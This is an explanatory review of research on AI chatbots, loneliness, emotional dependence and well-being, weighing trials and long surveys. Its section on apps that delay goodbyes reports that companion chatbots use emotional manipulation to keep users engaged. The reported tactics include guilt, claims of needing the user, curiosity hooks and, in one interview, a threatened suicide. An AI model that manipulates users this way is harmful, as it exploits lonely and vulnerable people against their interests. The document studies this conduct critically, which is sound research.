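After four weeks, the warmer versions had made no discernible difference to emotional or social health, so there was no clear health benefit to set against the attachment. The researchers scored emotional health from questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being, and social health from questionnaires on loneliness and social contact. The 95% confidence intervals exclude a benefit above 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and above 0.10 for social health. The upper limit for social health is about as large as the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured when people gave up AI.

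The warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank over the month. Participants who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was better off and the personal group was about the same. Emotional conversations may have done no harm but taken the place of something better. However, this comparison is again between the two studies, so it can't show that the conversations caused the difference.

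### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Averages can hide people who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant. They based liking on daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting on the weekly rating of sadness. The directions of the two trends give four profiles:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
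| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. To express how much an AI's behaviour raises the risk of this profile, they use the number needed to harm (NNH), a measure from epidemiology:

$$\text{NNH}=\frac{1}{p_{\text{exposed}}-p_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of each group with the profile. The NNH for warmer versions compared with colder ones was 23, so for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, we would expect one more to show the profile. The shares were roughly 25% and 21%, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. For people who discussed personal matters with a warmer version, compared with those who discussed policy with a colder one, the NNH was 11, with shares of roughly 27% and 18%.

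"Harm" here means a pattern in people's ratings, and only the direction of each trend counts. Someone whose liking fell from 70 to 68 while sadness rose from 20 to 23 fits the pattern. The wanting trend is based on only four answers to a single question. People came to like the colder versions more over time, so fewer of their users could show falling liking. The difference in risk could therefore come largely from changes in liking, without anyone having become more dependent.

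The statistical evidence is also weaker for the first figure than for the second. The researchers used one-sided tests, which test for an effect in only one direction, and found p = 0.025 for warmth alone and p = 0.002 for the combined result. Ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double these values, putting warmth alone at the edge of significance but leaving the combined result clearly significant.

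Clinicians use a much stricter standard. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes Onour Impram and Attila Szabo's review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. By the review's criteria, use becomes a problem when people lose control over it, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm. The profile includes none of these. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

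### Attachment in good relationships

People also miss their friends, and the excitement of a new friendship also fades, but people don't call a friendship harmful for those reasons. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. He thinks the danger is that users become vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

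Researchers disagree about whether these bonds are attachment in the full psychological sense. In attachment theory, attachment has four signs: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, according to D3, a Harvard research institute. Impram and Szabo concluded in their review that the evidence is not enough to show this. Kirk and colleagues' main measure covers only distress at separation.

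They test this objection against their own data. As a good relationship matures, the novelty wears off but the two people understand each other better. If the same were happening with the AI, participants should have felt better understood each week. Instead, their ratings of how connected and understood they felt fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Participants' sadness at parting grew while their sense of connection and understanding, one of the main things that make a relationship worth having, declined.

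This is good evidence that the month was not the start of an ordinary friendship, since people usually feel better understood after twenty conversations than after five. It is less clear that warmth made things worse overall. The estimates imply that users of the warmer versions felt better understood than users of the colder ones, by about 11 points in the first week and about 9 in the last. The AI was also a fairly old model that did not select its users or subjects, and people may have grown tired of short, scheduled conversations. A more capable assistant that someone turns to by choice could do better on the same test.

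### What a return visit can mean

OpenAI counts return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That interpretation fits a bookkeeper who comes back every morning because it gives her formulas that work. But suppose she also opens it every evening, enjoys it less each week and feels uneasy when she skips a day. Both habits would count as daily use in the company's figures.

Kirk and colleagues' profiles give some idea of how common the second habit might be. Among participants whose wanting grew, about a third liked the AI less over time. Wanting here means sadness at the end of the week, not returning to the AI. The trial can't show who would have returned by choice, because participants were paid to complete each week. But sadder participants did say they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

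Retention is still somewhat useful as a measure, because people abandon products that annoy or bore them. It is more informative alongside repeated enjoyment ratings from the same users. If they keep visiting at the same rate, steady or rising enjoyment suggests a benefit, while falling enjoyment would be a reason to look more closely.

### Apps that delay goodbyes

Some companies actively try to keep users engaged. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of such apps, found that none of them revealed that a feature cost money until the user had started to engage with it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave.

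The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing it. On three services, users did so in 12 to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. The researchers then tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the app and then said they were leaving. They ran this test 200 times per app, and two of them classified the replies.

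On five of the apps, 37% of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user, ranging from 59% on PolyBuzz and 57% on Talkie to 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for well-being and never used these tactics, so a companion chatbot can evidently work without them. Companies may not have intended all of the manipulation. On some apps the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which users create, and a character written as a jealous lover will object to a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or neither.

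To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

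| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that it is too early to go | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

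The largest effect, which the abstract describes as up to 14 times more engagement, was about 80 extra seconds. The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") made people curious, and the cruder replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite.

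The last column shows which tactics a company could detect from its own figures. Someone who reads that a chatbot can't live without her may decide to delete the app, and a company that watches long-term retention could notice. The hint kept people longest without making them more likely to want to quit, so it would look good on both measures. In a talk with the same title, De Freitas (2026) added that curiosity is less likely to keep people who suspect manipulation. But he told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at recognizing this tactic.

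These experiments lasted minutes, and most participants had no existing relationship with the chatbot. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion on Character.AI threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another woman hesitated to delete her app after an emotional farewell. The researchers found some participants through their public posts about AI relationships, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

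Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant, a kind of product De Freitas and colleagues did not test. One of the six told ChatGPT he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

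## What trials and long surveys find about loneliness and social contact

Some studies have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, others that they make no difference, and others that people feel slightly less lonely without them. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies compared chatbot use with different alternatives. Suppose a student who has just moved to a new city talks to a chatbot for half an hour every evening. After a month, she could be less lonely than if she had spent that time doing nothing, about as lonely as if she had done crosswords, and lonelier than if she had texted a classmate.

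Let $Y(c)$ be her loneliness after a month of activity $c$. Compared with that activity, the effect of the chatbot is

$$\tau_c = Y(\text{chatbot}) - Y(c)$$

A trial estimates the average of $\tau_c$ for the one or two alternatives the researchers chose. Outside a trial, a chatbot takes the place of a mixture of activities. If $p_c$ is the share of chatbot time that would otherwise have gone to activity $c$, the overall effect is roughly

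$$\tau=\sum_c p_c\,\tau_c$$

Suppose the chatbot leaves the student 3 points less lonely than doing nothing and 5 points lonelier than texting the classmate, on a scale from 0 to 100. If she would otherwise have spent four-fifths of those evenings doing nothing and the rest texting, she ends up 1.4 points less lonely on average, but if the split is half and half, she ends up 1 point lonelier. Two trials with different comparisons can therefore both be right without showing how chatbots affect people who choose to use them, because nobody knows how often those people would otherwise have been in touch with someone.

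### Relief after a conversation

The most favourable results come from studies that measure loneliness soon after a conversation. De Freitas and his co-authors ran several such studies for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). A session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also got more relief than they had expected.

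The researchers then ran a week-long study with a control group, and the companion again reduced loneliness. Their main analysis covered only people who completed all seven days. People who found the companion dull may have been more likely to drop out, so the researchers repeated the analysis including the dropouts and reached the same conclusion.

The relief is probably real, and it matters to someone who is awake at night with nobody to call. But a person can feel better after each conversation and be just as lonely a month later. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), also found in earlier work that people feel connected right after talking to a chatbot. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says chips are sensible to eat when you are starving and have nothing else, as long as they don't replace better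 food.

### Chatbots compared with word games or small talk

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play text-based word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups did so on about 20 of the 21 days, so people dropping the task can't explain the results.

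The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or participants' relationships with other people. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.4, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The result makes a large effect in either direction unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up assistants.

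Using word games as the comparison also makes one kind of harm undetectable. If chatbots reduce social contact mainly by taking up time, ten minutes of word games would do the same, and the two groups would not differ. The comparison is better at detecting effects specific to talking with a chatbot, such as comfort or a changed view of one's friends.

The one outcome that differed was the desire to connect with other people. After a week, chatbot users reported a stronger desire (1.95, against 1.46 in the word-game group), and the gap was almost as large after two weeks. The hopeful explanation is that talking to a chatbot reminds people that they would like company, and they then go and find it. The conversations may instead have made people want company without providing it. People's relationships didn't change within the three weeks, which gives little support to the hopeful explanation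 over that period.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers did not randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so people inclined to see it that way may notice or report more effects of any kind.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people in the UK. Some participants discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while others had a casual conversation with it. Three-quarters of those who asked for advice later said they had followed it. But two to three weeks after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was no better than that of the casual conversation group.

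A company that asked its users a few days later whether they had acted on an answer would count followed advice as a success. Luettgau and colleagues' result suggests that even this longer-term measure can miss whether the advice did any good. But everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't show how either group would have fared after talking to a friend or to nobody.

Talking to an AI assistant can also lead people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and two colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. They rated it no differently, so the AI's encouragement did not seem to have set them up for disappointment. Dunn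 thinks the AI helped most with how to begin.

### Texting a classmate

Dunn's group also ran one of the few studies to compare a chatbot with a person over more than a day. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly divided 296 first-semester university students into three groups. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another texted a chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers used findings from research on relationships to design Sam to give steady support. Texting took little time in either group. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that eight to ten messages a day was typical.

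Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of two other groups, one of which texted a chatbot, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the students who texted a person became significantly less lonely. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that lead author Ruo-Ning Li had expected the chatbot to work about as well as a person.

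To compare this with other studies, we can assume the students' scores had the same average and spread as those in Fang and colleagues' trial. A 7% difference would then be about 0.16 points on the 1-to-4 scale, or d = 0.2. That is a small effect, but large for an intervention of a few text messages a day.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of having a human text partner because, as Metko notes in a summary of the research, the paired students met in person at the start. They were also at the same university and in the same stage of life, so they could run into each other on campus or become friends. Knowing one face in the lecture hall might have made a lonely student feel better even if the texts were dull. This hardly matters to a university deciding how to help its new students, because meeting in person is one advantage a classmate has over a chatbot.

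If the groups were equal in size, the result for human contact comes from only about 50 pairs. Two students who get on well both become less lonely, so their results are not independent and count for less than two separate ones. The comparison between Sam and the journal is also imprecise enough that Sam could have been slightly better or worse than writing a sentence a day. Li and colleagues call their findings initial evidence.

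This result seems to contradict De Freitas and his co-authors, who found an AI companion about as good as a person at reducing loneliness. The difference in the studies' lengths may explain why. In a single session, a stranger knows no more about you than a chatbot does and may be less attentive. After two weeks, the stranger has become an acquaintance who remembers that you had an exam and may invite you to lunch.

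It is also unclear how often a student who opens a chatbot could have texted a willing classmate instead. The researchers found the partner, arranged the meeting and gave both students a reason to write. Without this help, many new students would have texted nobody. For them the journal is the fairer comparison, and the chatbot group did no worse and little better than the journal group.

### Versions of the same chatbot

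Trials that compare versions of a chatbot are the easiest for developers to act on, because they test choices developers already make. Fang and colleagues' trial, a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared nine combinations of format and topic. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The 981 participants, about 109 per combination, used ChatGPT for an average of just over five minutes a day for 28 days.

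In the latest version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. The conditions did change how the chatbot and the participants behaved in their conversations, so similarity between the nine versions doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

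The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported differences between conditions that many articles still repeat. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, for example, describes voice as reducing loneliness and dependence compared with text at low to moderate use, but with a smaller benefit for heavy users. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), also reports that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot.

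Adjusting for time spent can create a difference where there is none. Participants chose how long to talk after the researchers assigned them a version, so the version may have influenced their choice. Suppose people talk longer by voice because speaking is more comfortable than typing. An ordinary participant might then spend ten minutes a day with the voice version, while only an unusually lonely one would type for that long. Comparing voice and text users who both spent ten minutes would then mean comparing ordinary people with lonely ones, and voice would look beneficial even if it did nothing. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the finding of no significant effect.

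Phang and colleagues report that participants in all nine conditions were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but also socialized less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. For example, people who sign up for a study in a bad week tend to feel better a month later, whatever they do. The result can be quoted selectively to argue either that ChatGPT relieves loneliness or that it isolates people.

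Other comparisons between versions gave similarly small results. Kirk and colleagues' warmer AI had no discernible effect on social health, and Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot had no discernible effect on the time participants spent with others. A company that tested only such variations could conclude that its design choices hardly affect contact between people, but it wouldn't know whether the product as a whole does, because everyone in the test would be using it.

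### Why heavier users report more loneliness

Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users outside the trial and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode over three months, according to Gizmodo. Very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. So a few per cent of users can be in trouble even when the average user is unaffected. In a product with a billion users, each per cent is ten million people.

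Neither this analysis nor the trial shows that heavy use causes loneliness, and OpenAI presents the links with usage as correlations. People chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. Fang asks in the AI Frontiers article whether loneliness or heavy use comes first. Gizmodo reports that the people who said they felt more alone after heavy use had tended to feel fairly alone beforehand.

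The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. This helps, but it doesn't settle whether chatbot use made people lonelier, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. Suppose two participants both score 2.5 on the first day. One usually scores 2.2 and is having a bad day, while the other usually scores 2.8 and is having a good one. The second participant is really lonelier, so she talks to the chatbot twice as much. At the end of the month, both are back at their usual scores. After adjusting for the first score, the two would look equally lonely at the start, and the one who used the chatbot more would seem to have become lonelier, although the chatbot had no effect on either of them.

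In an exploratory analysis in the companion study by De Freitas and his co-authors, people who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness (p = 0.046), while the length of their messages made no difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that heavy users are lonelier at the end of a month, but both results could occur if lonelier people write more. They would still be lonelier at the end of the month, and their loneliness would have more room to fall after a conversation. The correlation is only just significant, so it could also be chance.

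The correlation between use and loneliness also varies across studies. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Their model, which included factors such as neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood), the size of people's social networks and problematic use, explained about half of the variation in users' loneliness. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes worse well-being among people who confided more in an AI companion.

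Findings about depression can change a lot when researchers follow people over time. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. About one in ten used generative AI every day, and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher than other people's, Malay Mail (2026) reports. If 20 in 100 other people had such symptoms, between 24 and 25 in 100 daily users would. Researchers surveyed each person only once, so the results can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first.

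Four months later, the same team published a follow-up, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, using three rounds of survey data. In an emulated trial, researchers treat one round of a survey as if it were the start of an experiment. They compare AI users with non-users who are otherwise as similar as the data allow, and check which group has more depressive symptoms later. Perlis and colleagues found no association between AI use and later symptoms, and the effect didn't differ significantly between kinds of people. They conclude that AI use is unlikely to cause depression in most US adults, but don't rule out harm to vulnerable individuals.

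The follow-up is stronger evidence about cause than the original survey, though matching can't remove differences the survey didn't record. It also measured depression rather than loneliness or social contact, and covered every kind of AI use, including work and school.

### Following the same people for a year

No trial of a chatbot's social effects has lasted a year. The closest substitute is a survey that questions the same people several times. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months, including for advice on life decisions and regular social conversations as well as companionship. In each survey, 26% to 30%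 had done so.

Repeated surveys make it possible to separate the two directions of influence by their order in time. In simplified form, researchers estimate two equations together:

$$L_{i,t+1}=a_i+\phi L_{it}+\beta U_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

$$U_{i,t+1}=b_i+\psi U_{it}+\gamma L_{it}+\eta_{it}$$

$L_{it}$ is person $i$'s loneliness at survey $t$, and $U_{it}$ is their social use of chatbots. The constants $a_i$ and $b_i$ stand for stable differences between people, such as temperament. The terms with $\phi$ and $\psi$ are included because people who are lonely or use chatbots a lot in one survey will probably still do so in the next, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ stand for everything else. The two numbers of interest are $\beta$, which measures whether use predicts later loneliness, and $\gamma$, which measures whether loneliness predicts later use.

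Suppose the student feels lonelier than usual in January and uses chatbots more than usual in May. If many people show this pattern, $\gamma$ is positive. If people who use chatbots more than usual in May tend to be lonelier than usual in September, $\beta$ is positive. Both can be positive at once, and a survey at a single time couldn't separate them.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. The first measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated from others people had felt. Isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation four months after that. The second was a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

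Dunn thinks the results differ because one feeling is more stable than the other. Social connection is partly a view people have of themselves, built up over many years, so she would not expect a few months of chatbot use to change it much. How isolated someone has felt recently can change more easily.

This explanation is reasonable, but others also fit the data. A result can be significant for one measure and not for the other even if the true effects are almost the same size. A single question also measures less than a broad questionnaire, so the extra isolation may be a passing mood or an early sign of a change that would take more than a year to affect people's overall sense of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

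Time order is also weaker evidence of cause than randomization. Someone slowly sliding into a bad period might start staying up late with a chatbot and only months later feel cut off, even though the chatbot use didn't cause the isolation. The researchers tried to account for some other possible causes by asking about moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that people felt less connected in the months after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. Breakups therefore probably don't explain the link, although a gradual change in health or mood still could.

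Only 979 people, or 46%, answered all four surveys, and about a third answered one or two. At any given survey, most participants reported never using chatbots socially, so much of the information about changes in use comes from a few hundred people. Because the surveys were four months apart, the study would probably miss a chatbot relieving or worsening loneliness for two weeks.

The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely, because both measures support the first claim. This is a reason to distrust the correlations between heavy use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial and elsewhere, since some correlation would appear even if chatbots were harmless.

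If loneliness increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases loneliness, the two could reinforce each other at a rate that depends on the size of both effects. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in isolation increases use by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, and use has an equally large effect on later isolation. After eight months, the original rise would have added only 0.01 standard deviations to isolation, too little to notice. A serious spiral would require much larger effects, which might exist in a minority of users without being visible in the average.

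Longer studies will also have to allow for a decline in conversation that began before chatbots. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Valeria Pfeifer analysed audio from over 2,000 people in 22 studies, who wore devices that recorded short, random samples of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28% in total. Pfeifer suspects that text messages and other technology explain much of the decline. If the trend has continued, researchers who find people talking less in 2030 than in 2022 could not attribute the whole difference to AI. They could, however, use such recordings to measure contact without relying on what people remember.

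### Fitting the results together

Over several weeks, talking with a chatbot seems to reduce loneliness about as much as playing a word game or keeping a one-sentence journal, and less than talking with a classmate. If so, chatbot use makes people lonelier when it replaces contact with others, and makes little difference when they would have been alone anyway. In Li and colleagues' trial, the difference between the chatbot and classmate groups was about 7% of students' initial loneliness. If one in ten chatbot conversations replaced one with a classmate, the overall effect under the formula from the beginning would be about 0.7%, too small for any of these studies to detect.

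Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect, about 0.10 standard deviations, in their deactivation experiment. By the rough conversion above, an effect this large would require half of people's chatbot use to displace contact as valuable as texting a classmate. That seems like a lot for people who mostly use ChatGPT for work. The contact they regained may have been worth more than a text to a stranger, since much of it was in person, or they may have benefited from less screen time. The estimate could also be too high. The calculation combines results from students and regular ChatGPT users, and from light and heavier use, so it can only help identify what to study further.

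Hardly any of these studies focused on very lonely people. Dunn calls the effect of chatbots on this group an urgent question, because companies that offer them chatbots with good intentions may still worsen their isolation. Very lonely people may have the fewest alternatives to a chatbot and so benefit more from one, but they may also lose the most if it replaces their last regular contact with another person.

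The table lists the studies that followed people for at least two weeks and measured loneliness, contact or well-being.

| Study | Comparison | Length | People | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Giving up assistants for 14 days or for one | 2 weeks | 625 | Loneliness, people met | Less lonely and met more people without assistants |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 2 weeks | 296 | Loneliness | Fell only with a fellow student |
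| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | 3 weeks | 183 | Loneliness, social health | No significant difference |
| Luettgau and colleagues | AI advice or casual talk with AI | 2–3 weeks | 2,302 | Well-being | No lasting difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | 1,364 | Satisfaction with others, time with others | Satisfaction slightly lower, time unchanged |
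| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder AI | 4 weeks | 2,028 | Social health | No discernible difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, personal or other subjects | 4 weeks | 981 | Loneliness, socializing | No significant difference; heavier users did worse (correlation) |
| Folk and Dunn | Same people at different times, not randomized | 12 months | 2,149 | Emotional isolation, social connection | More use predicted more isolation, but not less connection |

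## From effects on one user to effects on a population

When participants in Zhao and colleagues' study gave up assistants, their loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. Few people would notice a change that small in themselves. But if assistants made a whole country lonelier by the same amount, many people would go from moderate to severe loneliness.

Suppose loneliness scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and call people severely lonely if they score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. On the ULS-8, with the average and spread of Fang and colleagues' participants, that means a score above about 3.4 on the scale from 1 to 4. If everyone's score rises by $\delta$ standard deviations, the share of people above a cutoff $c$ becomes

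$$S(\delta)=1-\Phi(c-\delta)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $c=1.5$, the share is 6.7% before the shift and 8.1% after a shift of 0.10. That is 1.4 million more severely lonely people per 100 million, an increase of about a fifth.

The figure of 1.4 million sounds more dramatic than it is, because the people who cross the cutoff were already just below it and each has become only 0.08 points lonelier. It's equally correct to say that 100 million people each became very slightly lonelier. The count matters most if something changes at the cutoff, for instance if people above it start to avoid company or need treatment.

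The calculation also assumes that everyone shifts equally, that the experiment's result applies to everyone, and that the effect lasts. None of these is likely to be exactly true. Zhao and colleagues studied only regular ChatGPT users, and the effect of stopping may not mirror the effect of starting. In the Pew survey, 24% of US adults used a chatbot daily. If only a random 24% of people shift by 0.10, the increase is about 330,000 per 100 million. The uncertainty in the experiment's estimate matters even more. At the two ends of its confidence interval, 0.01 and 0.19, shifting the whole population would add 130,000 or 2.8 million people per 100 million.

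A technology's early effects on its users don't always last. In 1998, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his team reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the team returned to the same households, these effects had largely disappeared, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). The effects of AI assistants could also fade, or they could grow as people lose the habit of asking each other.

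### Noise and bias in small averages

Multiplying a small effect by 100 million also multiplies any error in it, and a sceptic can reasonably say that average effects this small are often noise or bias. Zhao and colleagues' sample was small for detecting an effect of this size, and 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the group giving up AI.

Suppose only the control group's dropouts differed from the people who stayed. To produce the whole result, the dropouts' loneliness would have had to develop about 0.39 standard deviations more favourably, because 0.26 × 0.39 is about 0.10. If dropouts differed in the same way in both groups, most of the bias would cancel out, and the gap would have to be about 0.86. Even 0.39 is nearly four times the effect itself, so dropout probably doesn't explain everything. A gap of 0.2 is easier to believe and could explain half of the effect.

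Experiments on giving up social media have found small effects, and the larger experiments found smaller ones. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that giving up Facebook for four weeks improved people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reported two much larger experiments, with more than 35,000 people in total. Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04.

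The outcomes and periods differed, so this was not an exact repetition, but the effect shrank and did not disappear. If the effect of assistants on loneliness shrank by a third, as the Facebook effect did, the 1.4 million would become about 900,000. Adding participants reduces noise but not every kind of bias. People in all these experiments knew what they had given up, which could inflate the measured benefit however large the sample.

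### Who becomes lonelier

The same average change can also have very different consequences, depending on how it is distributed across the population. In the table, loneliness rises by an average of 0.10 standard deviations in every row after the first, but in the last three rows the entire increase occurs among one-fifth of the population.

| Who becomes lonelier | Increase for each of them | Severely lonely | Extra people per 100 million |
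|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 6.7% | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.10 | 8.1% | 1.4 million |
| A random fifth | 0.50 | 8.5% | 1.8 million |
| The loneliest fifth | 0.50 | 15.9% | 9.2 million |
| The least lonely fifth | 0.50 | 6.7% | 0 |

If a trial reports only the average, readers can't tell which of the last four rows applies. Whether the effect falls on the loneliest people matters much more than whether the average is 0.10 or 0.07.

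Effects may differ between people. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with feeling better for some, feeling worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. They point out that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, but also that researchers who look for subgroups can easily get unreliable results.

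### Character.AI users with few close ties

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a large study of this question for companion chatbots. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, more than a year after the researchers first circulated it. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages. They measured close ties by asking participants how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters.

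Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot, and 93% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, so it doesn't follow that nearly everyone was looking for a friend.

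People with fewer close ties were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation in the number of close ties. They were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, the link with close ties was about as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. They found no link in the donated chats.

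Companionship users reported lower well-being than people who used chatbots equally intensively for other reasons (coefficient −0.48). The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more to them, but only when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for using chatbots. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. A company that looked only at hours of use could therefore conclude that its heaviest users were doing well and overlook those who used its chatbot for companionship.

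Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the link between companionship use and well-being depended on how many close ties a person had, as it might if such use did most harm to people with few. Their additional tests favoured a model without any such difference. But only about 133 people had named companionship as their main reason for use, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a noticeably stronger link among isolated users.

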